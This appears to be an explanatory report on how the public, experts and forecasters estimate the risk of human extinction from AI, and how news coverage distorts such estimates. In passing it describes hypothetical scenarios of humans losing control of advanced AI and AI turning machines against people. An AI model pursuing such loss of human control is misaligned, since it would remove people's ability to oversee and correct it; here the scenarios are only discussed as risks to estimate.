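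The political split is also hard to explain by headlines alone. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, against 60% of Donald Trump's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) summarises a poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI very serious. Many conservatives may have taken their view from President Trump, who had been dismissing the warnings, rather than from the headlines. They may also have read different news.

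The experiments make it plausible that the September coverage raised concern somewhat. Measuring how much would require asking the same people the same question just before and after the coverage. The coverage also gave pollsters a reason to ask about extinction, and Quinnipiac's release begins by mentioning the recent warnings about rogue AI agents. More polls led to more headlines about public fear, which would have happened even if opinion had not changed.

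About half of the respondents to the Politico survey thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### AI beside the older threats

People who worry about AI may also worry about many other things. YouGov's second poll of April 2023 asked about nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, and AI came fifth. In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 American adult citizens a list and asked them to choose up to three causes they thought most likely (YouGov, 2025). AI came fifth again, but with a much lower percentage.

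| Possible cause of extinction | Concerned, April 2023 | Among up to three most likely, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

The two polls are more than two years apart, but time doesn't explain the difference for AI. In June 2025, 43% of respondents to YouGov's concern question still said they were concerned about AI, and less than two months later only 16% picked it from the list. People who rate threats one at a time can say they are concerned about all of them, as one American in ten did in 2023, while people who can choose only three have to compare them. A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about an alien invasion, for example, but almost nobody chose it when they had only three choices.

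Rankings also distort opinion, because other threats can crowd out AI. In the 2025 poll, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI, the reverse of the political gap in 2026. But 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so a Democrat who was as worried about AI as a Republican had fewer choices left for it.

YouGov (2023) found that 5% of Britons put AI among their top three causes of extinction in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement. AI was the only cause whose share rose between February 2022 and mid-2023. The share of people who expected an extinction event in their lifetime barely changed, from 9% to 11%. The news seems to have affected which causes people named much more than whether they expected extinction. ChatGPT was also released during this period, so the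 rise can't be due to the statement alone.

### Why people misjudge these risks

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people estimate how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. It often works because common things are easy to remember, but news coverage can make a rare thing just as memorable. In January 2022, YouGov found that 43% of Britons considered nuclear war one of the most likely causes of human extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the figure rose to 61%, while the figures for other causes stayed about the same. Part of that rise was reasonable, since the invasion did make nuclear war more likely, but it is hard to say how much came from vivid news. The same is true of concern about AI in September 2026.

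People react to the nature of a danger as well as its size. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes how members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgments followed annual deaths. Other people gave weight to dread, which is greatest for uncontrollable and catastrophic dangers, and to whether a danger was new and poorly understood. Human extinction by AI has all these features. But it has no annual death toll that could be used to correct the public's impression, and a danger nobody knows how to control may deserve some extra worry.

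In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain much of the concern. Age may account for part of the gap, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over.

Readers also have trouble telling small probabilities apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a chemical plant with a small yearly chance of a deadly accident. People who read that the chance was 1 in 100,000 judged the plant about as risky as people who read 1 in 10 million, although the first risk is a hundred times greater. People distinguished between the risks only when they had detailed comparisons with more familiar ones.

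The same difficulty probably affects estimates of extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that when it earlier surveyed Americans on the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Many who answered 1% may have meant only "very unlikely" and might have given the same answer for a risk a thousand times smaller. A poll that offers "small", "moderate" and "significant" avoids false precision, but leaves each respondent to decide what "moderate" means.

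Naming a cause can also make a disaster seem more worrying. Early in its April 2023 poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43% were concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. This is inconsistent, because the risk of human extinction includes the risk of extinction by nuclear weapons. A headline that names AI as the cause may have a similar effect.

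Repeated alarms can instead make people stop listening. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. The evidence of fatigue about AI is much weaker. Concern in YouGov's polls fell between 2023 and March 2025 but recovered within months, and people may have been thinking about other news rather than tiring of the subject. A tornado warning also proves right or wrong within hours, whereas Hawking's warning about AI gave no date. Readers who have seen extinction headlines since 2014 may still feel that the warnings have failed.

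Trippenbach and colleagues point to other reasons why extinction warnings haven't led to sustained public action. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and a message about all of humanity may have no connection to their own lives. The Argument's pollsters similarly think voters treat the danger as theoretical as long as they see no effects around them.

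### Too much fear and too little

Readers can overestimate or underestimate the risk. The 17% of Politico respondents who chose "almost certain" were more confident than Hinton or Amodei, whose published estimates are between 10% and 25%. The question set no date, so some may have been thinking of centuries rather than years, but even then very few experts would support that answer. The 7% who saw no risk at all were also more certain than the evidence justifies.

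Some respected publications have dismissed warnings about AI and extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how societies assess extreme risks, criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and address present harms. The essay also cites a Washington Post article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical". The risk is hypothetical, but so is a nuclear war between two superpowers, and few people think governments should ignore that. The Nature editorial would have a stronger case if talk of extinction made readers less concerned about present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that it does.

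Too much fear can cause needless distress, bad laws and the loss of benefits AI might have brought, such as better medicine. Too little can leave people unprepared for a disaster that would allow no second attempt. The lack of a second attempt is a good reason to take precautions against even a fairly small risk, but it doesn't make the risk any larger. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, so a reader who lowers an estimate of the risk from "almost certain" to 5% can still want strict safety rules.

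## Finding the original claim behind a headline

A headline can exaggerate a warning or play it down, and readers can't tell which without seeing the original. They can find where the claim first appeared and write down who made it, what event it describes, how likely the event is said to be, over what period, and under what conditions. They can then mark which of these details the headline changed.

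The original source is the place where the claim first appeared, such as a post, a recorded interview, a scientific paper or a survey's own results. News stories often link to it, and when they don't, searching for a quoted phrase will usually find it. Sometimes the number in a report that makes the news comes from an older study, which is then the one to read. If the source is a social media post, the author's other posts from the same few days are worth reading too, because people often add a qualification later.

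If the original lacks one of the five parts, the entry for that part should be "none", because guessing what the speaker meant can turn a vague worry into a forecast of extinction.

### What Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano said

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026, he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his main claim, that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

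Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries of it. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who can see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

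Two colleagues soon backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, or how to supervise AI systems too capable for people to check directly. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

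Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, also shared the concern. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios quotes a conditional version of his warning, which applies if superintelligence is built without more robust alignment.

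| Speaker | Event | Probability | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | None ("could") | End of the decade | None |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | More than 10% | September 2036 | None |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None ("could") | Next few years | None |
| Christiano, quoted by Chivers | Irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | "Very near term" | None |
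| Christiano, quoted by Axios | Permanent loss of control, after which most people "could die" | "I expect" for the loss of control | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment |

Only Hubinger gave a number, a date and a clearly defined event, so readers can compare only his claim directly with other forecasts. Coxon and Marks were partly describing what their colleagues believe. They were well placed to know, but neither said how many colleagues they meant.

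### How the retellings changed it

Hubinger qualified his estimate by saying that existing models were low-risk but future ones worried him. GDN Online, the website of a Bahraini newspaper, and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* both reported this. Axios and The Next Web left it out of their reports on the posts, although Axios did say that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat.

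Without that qualification, a reader could easily think that Hubinger saw a one in ten chance of today's chatbots killing everyone. But the qualification is no reason to reduce his 10% estimate. His sentence has no "if" in it, so the figure presumably already allows for the chance that nobody builds the more dangerous systems.

The change to the date was more serious. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's post as saying "within the next decade", but a few lines later gives his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Perhaps this came from confusing "the next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade". The new date cuts Hubinger's ten years to about four and makes him sound far more pessimistic. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030, though Hubinger didn't say how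 he would spread the risk over the decade.

Axios also blurred the dates. It opened by reporting that all three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon had given that deadline.

Other retellings changed the speaker. The headline of *Shut It Down*, from the South African news site Briefly, attributes the 10% estimate to a "former Anthropic employee" and leaves out the time horizon. Coxon had left the company, but Hubinger still worked there. This affects how a reader should judge the claim, since a former employee may have a grievance against the company, whereas a current employee could lose their salary.

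Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* presents a forecast by Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, as a threat by the company. Hubinger was saying what he feared would happen, and The Next Web explicitly called his figure a personal estimate rather than a company forecast.

Chivers' headline names the right speaker, Christiano, but doesn't quite match the event he described. His quote is about losing control of AI, which people might survive. In his other statement he went further and said that most people could die, which is still short of extinction.

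Retellings can also weaken a claim. Fortune (2026) paraphrased Coxon's warning as a belief among "some working on AI development" that the technology might threaten human life. Coxon's own words were "the people building AI" and "kill us all". A reader who saw only Fortune's paraphrase would think the view was less common and the feared outcome less extreme than Coxon had said.

The size of the audience also changed in the retelling. The same Fortune article said Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably lower. Another Fortune article (2026) put the view count at more than 150 million by 10 September, and the count for Hubinger's post at more than 10 million. A third Fortune article (2026) noted that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since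 2023. The attention was new, but the size of the audience is not evidence that the risk had grown.

### Dario Amodei's 25%

In September 2025, Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. The quote includes no time frame or conditions, and "really, really badly" could mean anything from a lasting dictatorship to human extinction.

Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, then lists Amodei at 10–25% in a table of p(doom) estimates. Anyone who reads both will conclude that Amodei put the chance of extinction as high as 25%. Shendruk didn't alter his number, but the definition changed what it referred to.

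If Amodei's 25% for bad outcomes includes extinction, his estimate for extinction alone can't be higher than 25%, but it could be far lower. If he thought one in five of those outcomes would end with everyone dead, it would be 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%. If he thought nearly all of them would, it would be close to 25%. His words fit both cases.

In *Is The World Ending?*, an article for the news site Health Policy Watch, Anderson (2026) handled the figure better by keeping Amodei's own words. But he listed it among several estimates of extinction, so a hurried reader could still mistake it for one of them.

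A figure can also be too vague to use. Shendruk's table gives the p(doom) of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "more than 0%", which could mean anything from one in a billion to 90% or higher.

### The Lancet Commission's list

A month later, a medical commission used a similarly vague phrase, "non-zero risk". On 11 October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its report at the World Health Summit in Berlin. The Lancet, a British medical journal, had announced the commission in 2022.

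Two days later, the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. published *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (McIntyre, 2026). In the article, McIntyre wrote that climate change, armed conflict and pandemics top the list. The headline and the article contradict each other about which threat comes first, and neither matches the Commission's own figures.

The Commission looked for the largest future health losses that policy could still prevent. It measured them in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, researchers modelled a best and a worst case up to 2100 and took the difference as the avoidable loss. The COVID-19 pandemic caused about half a billion DALYs.

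Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists all 17 threats. The Commission put two in a separate category for their "extinction potential": malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The other 15 each involve more than a billion avoidable DALYs, and they fall roughly into four groups:

- personal health: obesity, smoking, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
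- infection: natural pandemics and antimicrobial resistance
- the environment: climate change and air pollution
- society: conventional war, income inequality, low educational attainment, childhood malnutrition and the collapse of international health aid

Among these 15, obesity comes first, with 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs, or about 46 COVID-19 pandemics. Low educational attainment and income inequality come next. The three threats McIntyre put at the top are on the list, but none leads it. They may have come from the way the Commission's leaders introduced their work. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* summarizes an interview with one of the co-chairs. It calls pandemics, climate and conflicts the "familiar big three", which doesn't mean the three largest, before turning to factors that rank surprisingly high.

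The headline's "AI leads" may have a similar origin, since malicious use of AI is the first example in the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. It could also refer to the separate category. If the threats are ranked by their worst possible outcome, AI ties for first with nuclear war, which McIntyre left out of his headline. He also wrote in the subheading that all 17 threats "could end humanity", though they include smoking and high blood pressure.

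The Commission wrote that the two threats "carry risks of extinction in the next 75 years", a sentence McIntyre does quote. The sentence gives an event and a time frame but no probability. Natalia Kanem, the other co-chair, spoke of a "non-zero risk" at the launch. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to cause extinction this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to estimate the danger.

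Anderson traced the report's probabilities to the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament. The superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, gave AI-driven extinction by 2100 a 0.4% chance, and the AI specialists gave it 3%. These odds were people's judgments, not projections from data. Four years later, Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, nevertheless called the report the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of extinction this century "based on current data".

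McIntyre wrote that the list would be worth ignoring if it hadn't come from The Lancet. The journal's reputation is a good reason to take the estimates of obesity and air pollution seriously, because the Commission modelled them itself, but a much weaker reason to trust the extinction numbers, which the Commission took from other sources.

The event also changed between the two sources. The Commission named people's malicious use of AI, while the tournament's figures were for extinction caused by AI. McIntyre's article then described AI taking over the world's machines and turning them against their creators, which is loss of control rather than misuse. Hubinger's worry is also about systems becoming too powerful to control, so the Commission's report does not independently confirm his warning.

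Anderson found that Hubinger's figure was more than three times as high as the AI specialists', even though his covers only one decade and theirs runs to 2100. Both forecasts are about extinction from AI, so the comparison is fair. It shows that Hubinger was much more pessimistic than the typical specialist in 2022, but not how far specialists' views have changed since.

Other outlets kept different parts of the claim:

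- Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) has only AI in its page title, which is often what a search engine displays, but the headline on the article itself also includes nuclear war.
- Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) has both threats and the word "malicious" in its headline. The low likelihood of both dangers appears only in the summary below.

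### When "catastrophe" means 50 deaths

The choice of event can change the probability in a claim more than anything else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives an example from the May and June 2026 round of LEAP, the institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70% and the public at 35%.

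The experts also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave no single figure for this, because the chance depended on how quickly AI improves:

- If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, their median was 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100.
- If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, it was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

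For the same year, 2050, the smaller event is therefore between 12 and 62 times as likely as the larger one. This is unsurprising, since a tenth of the world's population is about 16 million times as many people as 50. A cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage would count as the smaller event even if it killed no one. The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An editor could call either event an "AI catastrophe", so a headline with "62% chance of AI catastrophe" would be accurate for the smaller event but would badly mislead readers who took it to mean the larger one.

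In the same survey, experts gave 50% odds that the smaller event, if it happens at all, will come by 2035. A reporter could easily leave out the "if" and report a 50% chance of an AI disaster by 2035. The chance is closer to 31%, which is the 62% chance that the event happens at all multiplied by 0.5.

Another 2026 survey used a definition of catastrophe that falls between these extremes. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions".

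In its announcement of the study, the University of Queensland (2026) defines a catastrophic outcome as one involving more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A purely financial disaster would qualify, so a probability of "catastrophe" in this study isn't necessarily a probability of mass death.

According to the announcement, the experts thought that if nobody acts to reduce the risks over the next five years, 18 of the 24 would be more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic. If governments and companies take pragmatic steps, they thought that number would fall to five. None of these figures estimates the chance of extinction.

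### Checking a dismissal

Claims that reject the warnings should be checked in the same way. On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon's post, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The Associated Press's headline about the remark began *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*.

Trump was talking about the destruction of humanity, but he gave no probability, time frame or condition. The headline also broadened this to "AI risks", which could include fraud, job losses and accidents.

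By calling the warnings a hoax, Trump accuses the people giving them of deliberate deception. That is a claim about their honesty, not about the size of the danger. There is fairly good evidence that they are honest. Coxon says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep, so he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation.

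GDN Online reported that Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, thought some of the talk could be "PR and marketing". But the posts also shocked her, and she said she would plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values. The posts would be poor marketing if investors reacted as she did.

The warnings could still be wrong, because sincere people make mistakes. AI might also be dangerous even if some executives were exaggerating to attract investors. The word "hoax" is therefore no reason to lower an estimate of extinction risk from, say, 5% to 1%.

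Shendruk makes a more careful case for scepticism, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the percentages are not statistics because nobody has measured the chance of extinction. That is true, but it counts against low estimates as much as high ones, since a sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% has no record of past extinctions to work from either. Her argument supports being less certain about the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

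She also points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This is a good reason to distrust prophets but weak evidence about extinction, because people can only look back on predictions of extinction that failed.

The Next Web mentions that some researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they don't think the field is heading for the jump in capability that the warnings describe. This kind of dismissal is more useful because it gives an event, a probability and a reason that readers can check against AI's progress. It still needs a time frame, since a researcher who expects no superintelligence by 2036 may be much less sure about 2100.

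## Judging how an expert's percentage was obtained

Every published percentage for extinction by AI is a judgment. Some are one person's guess in an interview. Others combine the answers of hundreds of people, or of forecasters who spent months arguing with one another. Who is asked, how the question is worded and how the answers are combined can each make the result several times higher or lower.

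### One person's statement

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger gave almost the same figure. Both gave a minimum, so either could have had 11% or 50% in mind. Ten per cent is also the kind of round number people choose when they mean that a risk is far too high.

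An outsider can't check an estimate like this unless the expert publishes the reasoning behind it. The reasoning is most useful when it breaks the disaster into steps, such as building superintelligence, losing control of it and everyone dying as a result, with a probability for each. A reader who disagrees about one step can then change its probability and multiply again.

Reporters also choose whom to quote. In the largest survey of AI researchers up to 2023, one in ten gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A reporter who wanted such an estimate would need to call about ten researchers to find one, and readers might never learn what the other nine said.

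Even specialists can distort an individual's estimate when they repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran that survey in October 2023, so the answers reflect what researchers thought then.

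For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues listed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They reached 18,459 of them by email and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to accept. Of those reached, 2,778 (15%) answered. Each saw a random selection of the questions, including one of three about extinction, and could type in any percentage.

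| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

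All of these estimates cover outcomes besides extinction. A respondent who expected humanity to survive but be powerless under AI rule could have given a high percentage for any of them.

The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction through AI of any kind. The first can't be more likely than the second, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. People could also use AI to kill everyone on purpose. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The longer question probably made extinction easier to imagine by describing how it could happen, much as naming nuclear weapons raised concern in YouGov's poll.

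The question's format also mattered. The question about long-run impact asked respondents to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and to assume that very capable machines would exist. That assumption should have raised their estimates of disaster, if it changed them at all. But the mean was only 9%, even though most of the same people also answered one of the other three questions. Perhaps having to divide 100% makes people notice how much they want to leave for the better outcomes.

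Wording also had a large effect on dates. Some respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people. Others gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 or 40 years. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

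### Median, mean and majority

For the broadest extinction question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The median better describes a typical researcher. However, someone who adopted the estimate of a randomly chosen respondent would, on average, get the mean. An outsider who doesn't know which researchers are right therefore has some reason to take the high answers seriously, rather than treating 5% as the view of the whole field.

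An editor could truthfully put 5%, 10%, 16% or 19% in a headline about this survey. "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance" would also be accurate for one wording of the question, since 51.4% of those who answered it gave 10% or more. Some reports mix these statistics up. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* calls the 5% a mean, which makes the mean look about a third of its actual size.

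### Who chose to answer

The 85% of researchers who didn't take part may have had different views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many other sceptics declined for the same reason, the medians are too high.

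But most people who ignored the email probably never saw the questions. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found nothing that would change the results much. A response rate of 15% is normal for such a large expert survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics have underestimated the survey's methods, perhaps partly because the group's write-up of the 2022 edition was brief.

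The choice of people surveyed can greatly affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the broadest extinction question. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. The audience answered more than two years after the researchers and picked from ranges instead of typing a number, which may explain some of the difference. But people who go to such an event are probably more worried than most, and that would explain much of it.

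*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The answers of better-informed experts deserve more weight if learning the arguments makes people worried, but not if worried people are simply more likely to learn the arguments.

Researchers give a different impression when they answer in their own words. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes an international survey in which more than 4,000 researchers were asked "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded from their answers that existential threats were not the main concern. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation,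 which is already here.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That figure measures support for a policy rather than the probability of extinction, so readers can't tell from it whether researchers have become more pessimistic about extinction since 2023.

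### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A survey respondent may spend a minute on a question. In the XPT, people had from June to October 2022 to make forecasts, explain them, read other people's reasons and change their minds. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics.

Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, says 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The organisers decided who was an expert by looking at applicants' publications and work history. They reported the median forecast for each group. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists.

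Organisers can reward forecasters for being right about next year, but they can't pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction in 2100. The XPT's organisers therefore tried bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe. Predicting others' forecasts well could be a sign of good judgment, or people with typical views may just find it easier to guess what is typical.

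Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that AI specialists and superforecasters did little to change each other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and a lack of shared information doesn't seem to explain the gap.

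Selection may explain some of it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Some work full-time on reducing such threats, so a tournament on the subject could hardly have excluded them. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually interested in extinction risk.

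### Percentages and odds

The XPT's organisers also gave some of the questions to 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the specialists'.

The organisers then tried another format with people from the same sample. They first gave ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2% (1 in 50).

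Taken literally, this means that the typical graduate thought AI was a third as likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 as a random baby was to become president. Probably few of them held this opinion, or had firmly believed in 2% before. People tend to fill in a blank before a percentage sign with a number between 1 and 99, and to choose very large values of X after seeing a list of rare events. The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

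The experiment is a good reason to ignore the exact percentage in any poll of the public about extinction. It is less clear whether it also undermines the experts' numbers. Grace and colleagues mention it as a warning about their own survey, but they think AI researchers would be less affected, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute also expected a smaller effect on the XPT's participants, who are used to probabilities or already had opinions on the subject. But even a much smaller effect could matter, since reference odds that lowered the specialists' 3% only tenfold would bring it to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' estimate.

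### A repeated panel

The AI Impacts researchers drew up a new list of people for each survey, so results could differ between editions because different people answered. LEAP avoids much of this problem by returning to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, the first to repeat a question from the opening round in the summer of 2025.

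Each group's headline figure is normally its median. In LEAP's May and June 2026 round, the experts gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, and gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress. The 2% isn't directly comparable with the AI Impacts median of 5%, because LEAP's catastrophe must kill more than a tenth of humanity, while the AI Impacts survey counts permanent disempowerment even if nobody dies.

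A panel is best at showing whether opinions are changing. If the same experts raise their estimate from one round to the next, they have probably changed their minds. The estimate itself is as uncertain as in any other survey.

### An ensemble of AI models

AIRO uses forecasts from AI models and none from humans. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in September 2026 with four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute chose them by their scores on an index of AI capabilities.

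In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four models search the web every week, and each submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the four models' probabilities, with each model weighted equally.

AIRO's first median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the LEAP experts' figure. The four forecasts behind it ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two must add up to 12%, which makes the mean of all four 5.25%. The mean is below the median because of the one low forecast, whereas in the AI Impacts survey the mean was above the median.

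AIRO can update its forecasts quickly and cheaply, and it can answer far more questions than people would be willing to. But its four models are not independent of each other. All of them were made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and they probably learned from much of the same text, including a great deal of human writing about extinction. They can also find the XPT, LEAP and news stories about Hubinger when they search the web. If AIRO's forecast rises after a month of frightening headlines, the models may have found new evidence or may just be repeating the headlines.

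### How the XPT's forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but the XPT also included questions about earlier dates. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to the results AI later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

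| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
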